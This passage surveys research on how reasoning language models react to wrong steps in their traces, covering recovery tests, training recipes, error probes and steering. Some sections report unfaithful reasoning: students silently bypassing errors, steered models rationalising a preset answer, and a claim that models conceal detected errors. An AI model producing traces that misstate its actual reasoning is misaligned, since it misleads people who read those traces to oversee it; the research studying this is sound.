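Using real mistakes avoids this problem but makes it harder to choose a fair sample. Yang and colleagues considered looking for every mistake in ordinary traces and checking whether the model recovered, but decided against it because such mistakes are hard to find and even to define. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and human checkers did part of this task by labelling the steps of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition problems. Errors often arose early and spread through steps that made sense locally, and a fresh continuation from the same point sometimes succeeded. But the labels count a step as invalid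 only if its error prevents the model from reaching the right answer, so they leave out mistakes that the model repaired.

Tests that begin with failed solutions have the same bias. Suppose a model makes 50 slips and 50 misconceptions, and recovers from slips 90% of the time and from misconceptions 10% of the time. Its true recovery rate is 50%. The failed solutions will contain 5 slips and 45 misconceptions, so new continuations from those errors will succeed only 18% of the time. Any mixture of easy and hard errors makes these tests underestimate recovery.

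Researchers can still use failed solutions to compare models if they choose the questions carefully. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) compares five models on 131 MATH500 questions that each model had answered both correctly and incorrectly at least once, so every model was capable of recovering. The researchers took one wrong response per model and question, cut it at every tenth of its length and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. Each model continues from its own errors, which makes the test realistic, but a model with milder errors will seem better at recovering. Also giving all the models the same prefixes would show whether they differ in how they treat an error or only in the errors they make.

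## Which training recipes make models follow wrong steps

Models with similar scores on mathematics benchmarks can respond very differently to misleading text in their own reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured this in 15 open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then trained small models to see which parts of a training recipe affect this response.

### A fragment of reasoning about another question

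Li and Goyal's recoverability test starts from a question that the model has already answered correctly. They cut off the model's reasoning at some point, add the words "Wait. Let me think", and paste in the first fifth of the same model's reasoning for a different question. In the pen problem, the reasoning might jump from 14 × 6 = 84 to the speed of a train. The model continues from the pasted text, and it recovers if it still reaches the right answer to the original question.

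Unlike a planted 82, the text about the train may contain no mistakes. The model can recover by dropping the train and going back to the pens, without recomputing anything. The test is still relevant because in both cases the model can use the question to reject the text, but it doesn't directly measure how a model treats a wrong step. The R1 distills that Yang and colleagues tested were good at recognising unrelated reasoning but poor at recognising wrong solutions, so a model could fail the two tests for different reasons.

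The clearest results come from 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts. Without the inserted text, the models should get close to 100% of these right, so we can attribute nearly all the failures to the insertion. The table shows recovery for some of the models, averaged over five insertion points from the start of the reasoning to 80% of the way through.

| Model | Reasoning training | Benchmark average | Recovery |
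|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distillation from QwQ-32B | 59.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 selected examples | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Distillation on 2.84 million examples, then RL | 82.6% | 33.4% |

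AM-Thinking-32B has the highest benchmark score of all 15 models and the second-lowest recovery rate. Its recovery rate barely changed when the fragments came from other models (33.9%). Its weakness seems specific to mathematics, because on coding problems it recovered 43.0% of the time, which is typical of the 32-billion-parameter models in the study (40.7% to 47.9%).

The recipes can't be ranked simply from this table. Distilled models are at the top and in the middle, and two models trained with RL did reasonably well while a third did very badly. The models also differ in size, which matters a lot when the fragment comes at the very start of the trace. In that position, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters recovered 97.0%, 71.0% and 32.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency for short unrelated texts in three model families, including one trained by SFT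 (s1.1) and one they describe as trained by RL (EXAONE Deep). So the larger models' weakness at the start of a trace probably doesn't come from one particular recipe.

Li and Goyal suspected that the opening of the reasoning matters because models usually restate the question there. When they kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's recovery at the earliest insertion point rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. That fits their explanation, but the other results are puzzling. An insertion 60% or 80% of the way through already comes after the opening, so keeping the opening should change nothing. Yet AM-Thinking's recovery rose by 34 points at 60%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell by 29.5 points at 80%. The runs with and without the original opening presumably differed in some other way, so restating the question may explain only part of the improvement at the earliest insertion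 point.

### What students take from their teachers

Li and Goyal fine-tuned the same base models on solutions from different teachers to separate the effect of the training recipe from the effects of model size and base model. The teachers were AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained the students only on solutions they counted as correct.

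All the students ended with similar scores on MATH-500. But from step 300 of training onwards, AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often than the others (p ≤ 0.005). In students with 7 billion parameters, the gap was significant at every checkpoint. It also held wherever in the reasoning the fragment appeared.

A student of a weak teacher recovers from wrong steps less often than a similar student of a better teacher, but a student's recovery rate can be quite different from its own teacher's. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B recovers more often than QwQ-32B, which wrote its training solutions.

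It is unclear how the weakness gets passed on. The students were trained on ordinary solutions, which contain no inserted fragments, so they never saw what AM-Thinking does after one. They must have learned something from the way it normally writes, which Li and Goyal call its reasoning style. This might include how often the model returns to the wording of the question or how readily it abandons an approach, but they did not test which features matter.

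### Does the inheritance result clear flawed data?

Li and Goyal conclude that weaknesses spread through distillation even when the training data contains no errors. If so, removing every flawed solution would not be enough to stop them from spreading.

The phrase "no errors" is probably too strong. Li and Goyal judge success by the final answer, and mathematicians found a wrong step in 18.8% of the MATH solutions with correct answers that Zheng and colleagues collected. Those solutions came from older models, but long reasoning traces also tend to contain mistakes that the model later repairs, so AM-Thinking's solutions could contain wrong steps too. Li and Goyal did not count these steps. The steps could explain the result only if AM-Thinking's solutions contained more of them than the other two teachers' solutions did, or built on them more often.

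The simpler reading is that a model can learn to follow misleading text without training on any flawed solutions. The star-graph models and the tiny arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong also learned from clean data, and they support this reading. Together, these results make it unlikely that models need flawed data to learn this behavior.

Whether flawed training data makes models more likely to follow wrong steps is still an open question, and Li and Goyal's test may not be able to detect such an effect. If spurious steps cause causal confusion, as Setlur and colleagues argue, the effect should appear when the prefix contains a familiar mistake. Li and Goyal's test uses a passage about a train, which does not resemble such a mistake. A more direct test would remove the wrong steps from AM-Thinking's solutions, retrain the student models, and plant arithmetic errors in their reasoning.

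### Reinforcement learning and data filtering

Li and Goyal next used RL with verifiable rewards to further train AM-Thinking's students from step 400, when SFT had stopped improving them. They used GRPO, which samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, while benchmark scores improved by only 5.4% to 7.6%. This closed the gap with the other two teachers' students. Continuing SFT to step 500 did not produce a comparable gain.

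Li and Goyal suggest that SFT shows a model only successful solutions, whereas RL also exposes it to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering. This is plausible, but they leave it for future work, and part of the gain could instead come from RL's tendency to make a model's correct answers more consistent. The test starts from correct answers, but some of these are lucky, and the model will often miss those questions on a second attempt. Qwen3-1.7B recovered on 91.3% of the questions it normally solved in eight out of eight attempts, but on only 40.9% of those it solved once in eight. Greater consistency would therefore raise the measured recovery rate even if the model treated the fragment exactly as before.

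Two published models help rule this out as the whole explanation. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that their developers trained further with RL on mathematics. Li and Goyal tested all three models on the same 200 questions, which each model reliably solves.

| Model | Benchmark average, mathematics | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, code |
|---|---|---|---|
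| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3% | 82.4% | 65.1% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8% | 88.0% | 74.6% |

The code column shows results on a separate set of coding problems. The improvement there is as large as in mathematics, which suggests that RL taught these models something fairly general about handling misplaced text.

RL doesn't guarantee good recovery, as AM-Thinking's history shows. These results also don't show how RL on ordinary problems affects a model's handling of wrong steps. Testing that requires prefixes with real mistakes, such as the 100 that *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses. The section on RL from wrong prefixes covers this question.

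The last of the controlled experiments was about the amount and selection of training data. The developers of LIMO-32B had argued that a few hundred carefully chosen examples are enough to teach a model to reason, and the model did well on benchmarks. Since it also had the worst recovery rate in mathematics, Li and Goyal trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on four datasets:

- about 8,000 solutions by QwQ-32B to problems of mixed difficulty
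- the same solutions plus the LIMO dataset
- the LIMO dataset alone, with about 800 examples
- 600 of the hardest problems, with long solutions.

Training on the two small datasets made recovery erratic rather than consistently poor. Checkpoints from the same training run could have nearly the same benchmark score but very different recovery rates. With the two large datasets, recovery hardly varied between such checkpoints. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its benchmark score would not notice the difference in recovery, and LIMO-32B's 29.3% may partly reflect which checkpoint its developers happened to release.

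The LIMO examples don't seem to make recovery unstable, because the second dataset contained all of them and gave stable results. The cause could be strict selection or the small number of examples, and the experiment didn't test these separately. Training on a random sample of 800 solutions from the large dataset would have done so.

### Correct solutions that a student cannot continue

A teacher's correct solution can also be hard for a student to use. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this in *Beyond Imitation* with a measure they call prefix recovery. They give a student the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a correct solution and sample four continuations from each point. The student's score for that solution is the share of the 12 continuations that reach the right answer.

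A high score means that the student can build on correct steps, which is the useful kind of dependence. Despite the name, it doesn't show that the student can recover from errors, because the prefix contains no planted error. A model that always follows the prefix could score very well here and still fail every test with a wrong prefix.

On 1,000 solutions, the average score rose from 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85.5% with 1.7 billion and 91.9% with 4 billion. Li and colleagues also split the solutions into robust and fragile groups by how well the smallest model could continue them. The gap between the groups shrank from 46.0 points in the smallest model to 14.4 in the largest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because solutions that a model failed to continue partly by bad luck will look easier in any new test. The larger models are also better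 at mathematics, and the score doesn't measure how often they would have succeeded from the question alone.

The measure is meant to help developers decide how to distil. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's solution rewards the student only for the token that the teacher actually wrote. A more expensive alternative compares the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the teacher's. If p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's, this method minimises the reverse KL divergence,

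Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely. It raised the smallest model's accuracy by 4.3 points on olympiad problems and 3.7 points on code. For the 4-billion-parameter model the gains were zero and 1.8 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is most useful for students that can continue some correct solutions and not others.

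Li and Goyal's results suggest that models that follow misleading text are no better at using correct text. In a companion test, they gave ten models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that the ten could almost never solve. None solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems. LIMO-32B solved 8.8%, about the same as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although LIMO-32B recovers from misleading text less than half as often. On problems that a model could already solve reliably, correct reasoning from another model did not hurt any of the 15 models tested, which all succeeded at least 98% of the time. A recipe can therefore improve recovery without making a model worse at building on good steps.

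### One model before and after reasoning training

The comparisons so far have been between models that had all learned to write long traces, so they don't show whether fine-tuning creates the dependence on wrong steps. A model might already have it after pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of ordinary text.

Jia and Mu tried to check this by comparing Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning. The comparison failed because the model before tuning wrote properly structured steps in at most 22% of cases, which left too few solutions to alter. A model has to learn the format of a worked solution before anyone can test how it treats a wrong step, and learning the format may itself teach the model how to treat wrong steps.

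Comparisons that begin with an instruction-tuned model are more informative. Tsui compared two Llama models with R1 distills of the same size. The table shows the blind spot for each. A negative value means the model did slightly better with errors in its own reply than with errors in the user's message.

| Where the planted error appears | Llama 8B | R1 distill, 8B | Llama 70B | R1 distill, 70B |
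|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to trivial questions | 83% | 49% | 46% | 11% |
| GSM8K solutions | 97% | 13% | 69% | −3% |
| Real mistakes from another model's solutions | 89% | 1% | 32% | −5% |

In the most striking case, the blind spot shrank because the model got better at correcting its own errors. With an error in its own GSM8K solution, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the right answer 1.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the R1 distill. These accuracy figures are needed because the blind spot is a ratio, so it could also shrink if a model got worse at correcting the user's errors.

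The larger pair compares a model before and after distillation, because DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter distill from the Llama model in the table. In the smaller pair, the distill and the instruction-tuned model Tsui compared it with were each trained separately from the original Llama model.

DeepSeek trained these distills by SFT alone, so SFT can make a model much less dependent on wrong steps. Whether it does may depend on the training solutions. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several public datasets. In typical instruction-tuning sets, the median solution contained none, while in two collections of reasoning traces the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui attributes models' ability to correct themselves to training on solutions that contain corrections, an explanation that a later section examines. This explanation would also fit the inheritance result if AM-Thinking's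 solutions turn out to contain fewer changes of direction than those of the other teachers.

Models may still follow wrong steps after such training. Qwen3 models can answer either directly or after a long reasoning trace, using the same weights. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-32B overcame errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time in the direct mode and 89.4% of the time in the reasoning mode. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 11.7% and 84.3%. A model's dependence on wrong steps therefore varies with the mode as well as the training recipe, and we shouldn't assume that a model which corrects itself in long traces will also do so in short answers.

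When researchers test a remedy, the reasoning model's ability before training also matters. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) collected 100 prefixes with errors to train Qwen3-4B on, but the model could already produce a correct continuation from 76 of them before that training.

### Right answers after an unchecked step

Anand disputes that distillation teaches student models to check their work. Anand's method, Mid-Thought State Perturbation, inserts an arithmetic error into a model's reasoning as the model works through a GSM8K problem. Anand tested two models trained by RL (DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini) and distilled student models from the Qwen and Llama families.

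The RL-trained models noticed the error and recovered up to 90.2% of the time. The students often reached the right answer too, but without addressing the error. Anand counts this as unfaithful reasoning and reports a rate of 47.8% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and 44.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama student. The rate rose with the size of the student.

This is silent bypass, the opposite of copying, because the wrong number plays no part in the result. It still suggests that the model didn't check the written step, since comparing the number with the question would have given it a reason to correct the error. Readers of the trace also get no warning that one of its lines is false.

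Carrying forward and silent bypass could both come from the same lack of checking. On an easy problem, a model may be able to get the answer from the question, whatever the trace contains. On a hard one it needs the intermediate result, and if it doesn't check that result, it will use a wrong one. The behavior of the Gemma model that Jia and Mu tested is consistent with this explanation. It bypassed the altered step in 94.5% of cases on GSM8K, but carried it forward far more often on the harder BBH tasks. Good results on easy problems may therefore be weak evidence of how a student will treat a wrong step that it needs.

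The same data cast doubt on Anand's claim that the problem lies in distillation. Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, bypassed errors on GSM8K more often than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which did so in 83.9% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, also instruction-tuned, did so in 79.7%. Most models seem to bypass errors silently when the problem is easy for them. This could also explain why Anand's larger students did it more often, since GSM8K is easier for a larger model.

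Jia and Mu credit RL for the low rate at which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B carried errors forward. But this model was trained by distillation, so their result is better evidence of what distillation can do.

Anand's comparison between teachers and students has other weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the largest student, so size could account for some of the difference. The two headline figures also measure different things. The 90.2% is the best recovery rate among the RL-trained models, while the 47.8% is how often a student bypassed the error, and a student may have explicitly corrected some of the remaining errors. Any count of bypasses also depends on the sorting instructions. Of the four versions Jia and Mu tried, the version whose results best matched human readers' judgments was the strictest about what counts as a correction.

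Anand also used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into probabilities for the next token, to look for the answer inside the larger students before they had written any reasoning. The correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens 94.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 33.9% when Anand removed the reasoning. Anand concludes that the trace works as a "dummy scratchpad" that gives the model more computation, and that the model doesn't verify the steps written there.

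The 94.1% is less impressive than it looks. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so if the test considered only the first token of the answer, a list of ten tokens could cover every possible digit. The drop to 33.9% is more informative, since it shows that these students evidently need their traces to solve most problems, even though they can often do without the one step that Anand changed.

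## What happens inside the model when a step is wrong

A model that carries 82 forward in the pen problem may have no internal sign of the mistake, or it may have one and not act on it. The text would read the same either way, so researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer.

Their usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations. For activations h, an error probe computes

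p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model itself may make no use of it. To test that, researchers intervene, which means changing the activations while the model is writing and checking whether the text changes.

### What error probes detect

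In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues trained probes on nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the activations at the end of a solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model works out that 52 cows give 260 liters of milk a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. The model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe gives the solution an error score of 0.932.

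The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The highest AUROC was 0.977, for Qwen2.5-72B.

That figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from cross-validation on 100 problems, with no test on new ones. The smallest model scored 0.918 in cross-validation but only 0.724 on 200 new problems, although the 3-billion-parameter model still scored 0.956 on them. The 72-billion-parameter model also solved only 33% of the problems, whereas Qwen 2.5 72B solved 85.1% of MATH-500 in Silver and colleagues' test. Yuan and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, so some of the "wrong" ones may just be unfinished, which a probe could easily detect.

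A probe given only the first step of the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions still reached 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors and conceal them, but a probe that succeeds before the mistake appears is predicting the mistake, and may only be responding to the problem's difficulty. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues could predict from the question alone, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that activations at this point reflect both how difficult humans find a problem and how often the model solves it.

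Yuan and colleagues checked whether problem difficulty explained the higher error scores of wrong solutions by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In four ordinary models, the wrong solutions still had higher scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. In the one reasoning model they tested, the wrong solutions had slightly lower scores, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

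The text may also contain more information than their word-based classifier could find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

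A wrong final answer is also different from a wrong step. Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from many points in each failed trace to find traces that were recoverable until one step made success very unlikely. At 8 billion parameters, the probe rated 81% of these traces, the failures most relevant here, as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the failures that stayed recoverable throughout. No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that used only the length of the trace. The AUROC figures are therefore better evidence that a model's activations help predict failure than that they register a particular mistake.

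### Attempts to act on the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve two Qwen models with the signal in four ways.

| Attempt | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or reverse the error signal while the model writes | From 53% to between 47% and 56% | From 60% to between 60% and 64% |
| Sample 12 solutions and keep the one with the lowest error score | 62%, against 75% for a majority vote | 70%, against 75% for a majority vote |
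| Ask the model to revise every solution | From 60% to 57% | From 70% to 67% |
| Blend in activations from a correct solution, half and half | From 65% to 0% | From 33% to 7% |

They compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. In their view, reasoning quality depends on computation spread over many layers, so there is no single feature to edit.

The experiments don't fully support this. Choosing among solutions and asking for a revision leave the signal inside the model unchanged. Blending activations from one text into another could garble the output whatever the signal does. The first attempt is the most relevant. It replaces h with

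h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's error direction scaled to length one. With α = 1 this removes the signal, and larger values reverse it. But if a model uses the signal to notice mistakes, removing it should make the model notice fewer of them. A better test would strengthen the signal and see whether the model corrects itself more often.

Yuan and colleagues also write that RL training does not close the gap between detecting errors and fixing them. But they report no interventions on a reasoning model, and the one they probed, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained by distillation, not RL. So their data don't show whether the signal can redirect an RL-trained model.

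A small artificial task gives cleaner evidence that the signal may be useless to the model. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on a version of Countdown whose solutions include dead ends and explicit steps back. A program can determine after each step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels don't depend on the final answer. By the end of a solution, probes predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then built candidate directions in three ways, one of which directly optimised for correct answers, and added them to the model's activations. None consistently improved its reasoning.

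Phan and colleagues helped models recover from wrong steps by strengthening an internal signal. They computed a "critique vector" by taking activations from runs in which a model answered correctly despite a planted error in its reasoning, and subtracting the average activations of ordinary correct runs. Adding this vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The vector also helped models find wrong steps in solutions written by other language models.

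It is less clear what the vector represents. It could make the model treat its written reasoning as less reliable in general, without detecting any specific mistake, and Qwen3-4B did become somewhat more likely to reject correct solutions. On ordinary problems, the vector raised that model's accuracy from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K but barely changed it on MATH500 (93.0% to 92.8%). A vector found using planted errors may not help much with errors the model makes itself.

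### Copying the number at the end

Small models may ignore correct steps if a solution ends in the wrong number. Liu (2026) tested this in *The Readout Shortcut*, using prefix completion on GSM8K problems that three small models had solved. Liu edited a solution, placed it in the model's reply, added the marker that comes before a final answer, and had the model write the answer.

| Solution in the prefix | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
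|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong answer at the end | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong steps, correct answer at the end | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |

Deleting the wrong answer raised accuracy by 5 to 32 points. In about three quarters of the problems this corrected, the models needed only one more operation to get from the last visible number to the answer. So the models could do the arithmetic but didn't do it when there was a number to copy.

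Liu also shuffled the steps. When the step with the answer stayed last, Qwen and Llama scored within a point of their results with the original order. When Liu added a new wrong number after a correct solution, these two models copied it 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma copied it 12% to 19% of the time, counting only the problems where the test worked properly for it.

Whether Qwen copies a number depends on how the text presents it as well as where it appears. Qwen copied the added number 89% of the time when the text presented it as the answer, 45% when it stood alone and 21% when it followed the word "Note". The model seems to use the last number that the text presents as an answer.

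To show that this happens in ordinary use, Liu points out that even the models' wrong answers matched the last number in their solutions more than 90% of the time. But a model that works out a wrong answer and writes it last would produce the same match. Reading off the result of a finished solution is also normally correct, so this test is weak evidence of how a model treats a wrong number halfway through.

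The effect has limits. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied wrong numbers that had been added less than a third of the time, although a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill copied them 71% of the time. On a logical deduction task with letters as answers, shuffled steps kept only 44% of their benefit for Qwen and 21% for Llama, compared with 68% and 83% on GSM8K. We would expect this drop if a copyable final number had made the order of steps unimportant on GSM8K, though the tasks differ in more than the answer format.

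*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that the effect persists in larger models. When the steps were correct but the final answer line was wrong, accuracy was at or near zero in models with 7 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. The two studies present the wrong answer differently, which may be why they disagree about models with around 7 billion parameters.

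A test that plants errors at the end of a solution may measure answer copying more than dependence on reasoning steps. Garcia found that corrupting the last third of a solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with an answer line, and by 4 points with that line removed.

Fine-tuning doesn't create this habit. Liu found it in models that had only been through pretraining, and instruction tuning made it stronger in Gemma.

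### An answer formed before the steps

Sometimes a model's answer is already set before it writes any steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Using activations from just before the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

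Pushing the activations towards the opposite answer often changed what the model concluded. In one case the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In others it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. However, the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so they may partly have changed the last word directly. The same method had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

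When the written steps contradict a model's early answer, the model often follows the steps, even if they are wrong. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probe was almost perfect on that task and the models barely needed written reasoning for it.

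Early answers probably matter less in arithmetic. Garcia found that models settled early on their final answer in fewer than 5% of cases while generating solutions.

### How models repair a damaged prompt

Models can often cope with errors in their input without being trained to. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small model on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. To see where the corruption mattered, they replaced activations at chosen positions with those from the original sequence. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the third or fourth layer, the effect was larger at clean positions, and in the last layers nearly all of it was at the position where the model predicts the next number. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed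 a similar pattern on questions with corrupted wording.

Detecting damage was much easier than repairing it. In the language models, a probe could separate damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly (0.96 to 1.00), whether or not the model then answered correctly. It was harder to predict from the first layer which damaged prompts the model would fail on (average AUROC 0.78).

Training on corrupted sequences with correct targets made the small model much more tolerant of corruption. The model originally kept 50% accuracy with up to 40% of the numbers corrupted. Fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted raised that limit to 90% and barely changed accuracy on clean sequences. Training with 90% of the numbers corrupted lowered clean accuracy to 60%. These training examples resemble solutions that drop their errors, and such solutions favour recomputing in the toy calculation.

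A wrong step is harder for the model to repair than a damaged sequence. A long sequence repeats its rule many times, so the model can still infer the rule from the intact numbers. In the pen problem, only the question provides evidence that 82 is wrong.

### A weak link or a by-product?

A model's activations may contain a signal that a step is wrong even when the model continues from that step, as when it writes that it has made a mistake and then repeats it. One explanation is that checking and computing happen in separate parts of the model, with only a weak link between them. If so, strengthening that link should make the model catch more errors, and training should be able to do this. The other explanation is that the signal is a by-product of something else, such as the difficulty of the problem. In that case, a probe could still use the signal to detect errors, but changing the signal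 would not change the reasoning.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a weak link of this kind in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They asked the models to judge short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models often detected the error, using attention heads in the middle layers that compare the two results. But if the solution also gave 16 as the final answer, the two numbers agreed and the models usually missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of such cases correctly, although it could always compute 5 + 8.

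The correct sum became readable only in higher layers, after the comparison had taken place. Feeding activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 improved accuracy on the consistent errors by about 81%, which is direct causal evidence of a missing connection between the layers that compute the sum and those that make the comparison. It also suggests why an error is hard to catch once it is carried forward, since the later numbers then agree with the wrong one. But the task was single-digit addition, and the models judged finished solutions instead of continuing them.

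There is also evidence that training can build such a link. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) identified a direction in the activations of the base Llama-3.1-8B model. Adding this direction made the R1 distill of that model backtrack, but did not make the base model do so. The direction existed before the reasoning training, which apparently connected it to backtracking.

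Much of the other evidence, including the probe results, is correlational and fits both explanations. For example, *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) found that when a trace goes wrong, the early layers rely mostly on the latest step and much less on the question. This reduced reliance on the question could cause the failure or result from it.

The two explanations may well apply to different signals. A general signal that the answer will be wrong looks more like a by-product, because it appears before any mistake and attempts to improve reasoning with it mostly failed. The weak-link explanation has better support for simple arithmetic errors. A model could get around the weak link by writing the calculation out again, because the higher layers' result then becomes text that the lower layers can process.

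## Supervised training on errors followed by corrections

If a model can detect a mistake but doesn't correct it, developers can train it on examples of corrections. They take a correct solution, insert a wrong step, and follow it with an admission of the mistake and the right step. In the pen problem, such an example would begin "14 × 6 = 82. I made a mistake. 14 × 6 = 84."

Ordinary SFT on this example teaches the admission and the right step but, as with any flawed solution, it also makes the model more likely to write 82 in the first place. Loss masking avoids this by leaving the wrong step out of the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the masked loss as

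−Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for all the others. The wrong step stays in the prefix, so the model still sees it when it predicts the admission and the correction.

### Corrections in pretraining

An early test of this recipe gave very good results. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on program-generated word problems. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations easy. The solution has to work out each quantity after the ones it depends on, and the usual mistake is to start on one too early.

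Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes of this kind into the solutions and called the result retry data. In one example, the solution starts to define the number of school daypacks in each film studio, which depends on a number that is still unknown. A special token then marks a retry, and the solution continues with a quantity whose inputs are already known.

The training problems had up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, a model trained on error-free solutions scored 78%, while models trained on solutions with a 50% chance of a mistake before each sentence scored about 94%. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so those trained on corrected mistakes had seen fewer problems. Letting the model trained on error-free solutions regenerate a sentence when a probe flagged a mistake raised its accuracy only to 80%.

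Masking was unnecessary here. It changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points across four mistake rates from 5% to 50%. Models trained with a 20% mistake rate averaged fewer than 0.3 retries per problem, so they didn't pick up a habit of making mistakes.

The reason is probably the same averaging that kept random wrong digits from doing much harm to Havrilla and Iyer's addition models. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute, eight are not, and half of the time the solution wrongly continues with a random one of the eight. Each right choice then comes next in 25% of cases and each wrong one in about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still choose correctly. Averaging would help less if the same mistake kept recurring, as a model's own mistakes tend to.

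Retry data can also lower accuracy. Ye and colleagues tried an easier-to-produce version, in which the "mistake" was a random later sentence from the same solution. Inserting these mistakes at a 10% rate raised average accuracy from 91.8% to 95.5%, but a 50% rate lowered it to 74.6%. Some of the later sentences were already possible steps at that point, so the model may have learned to retract valid steps.

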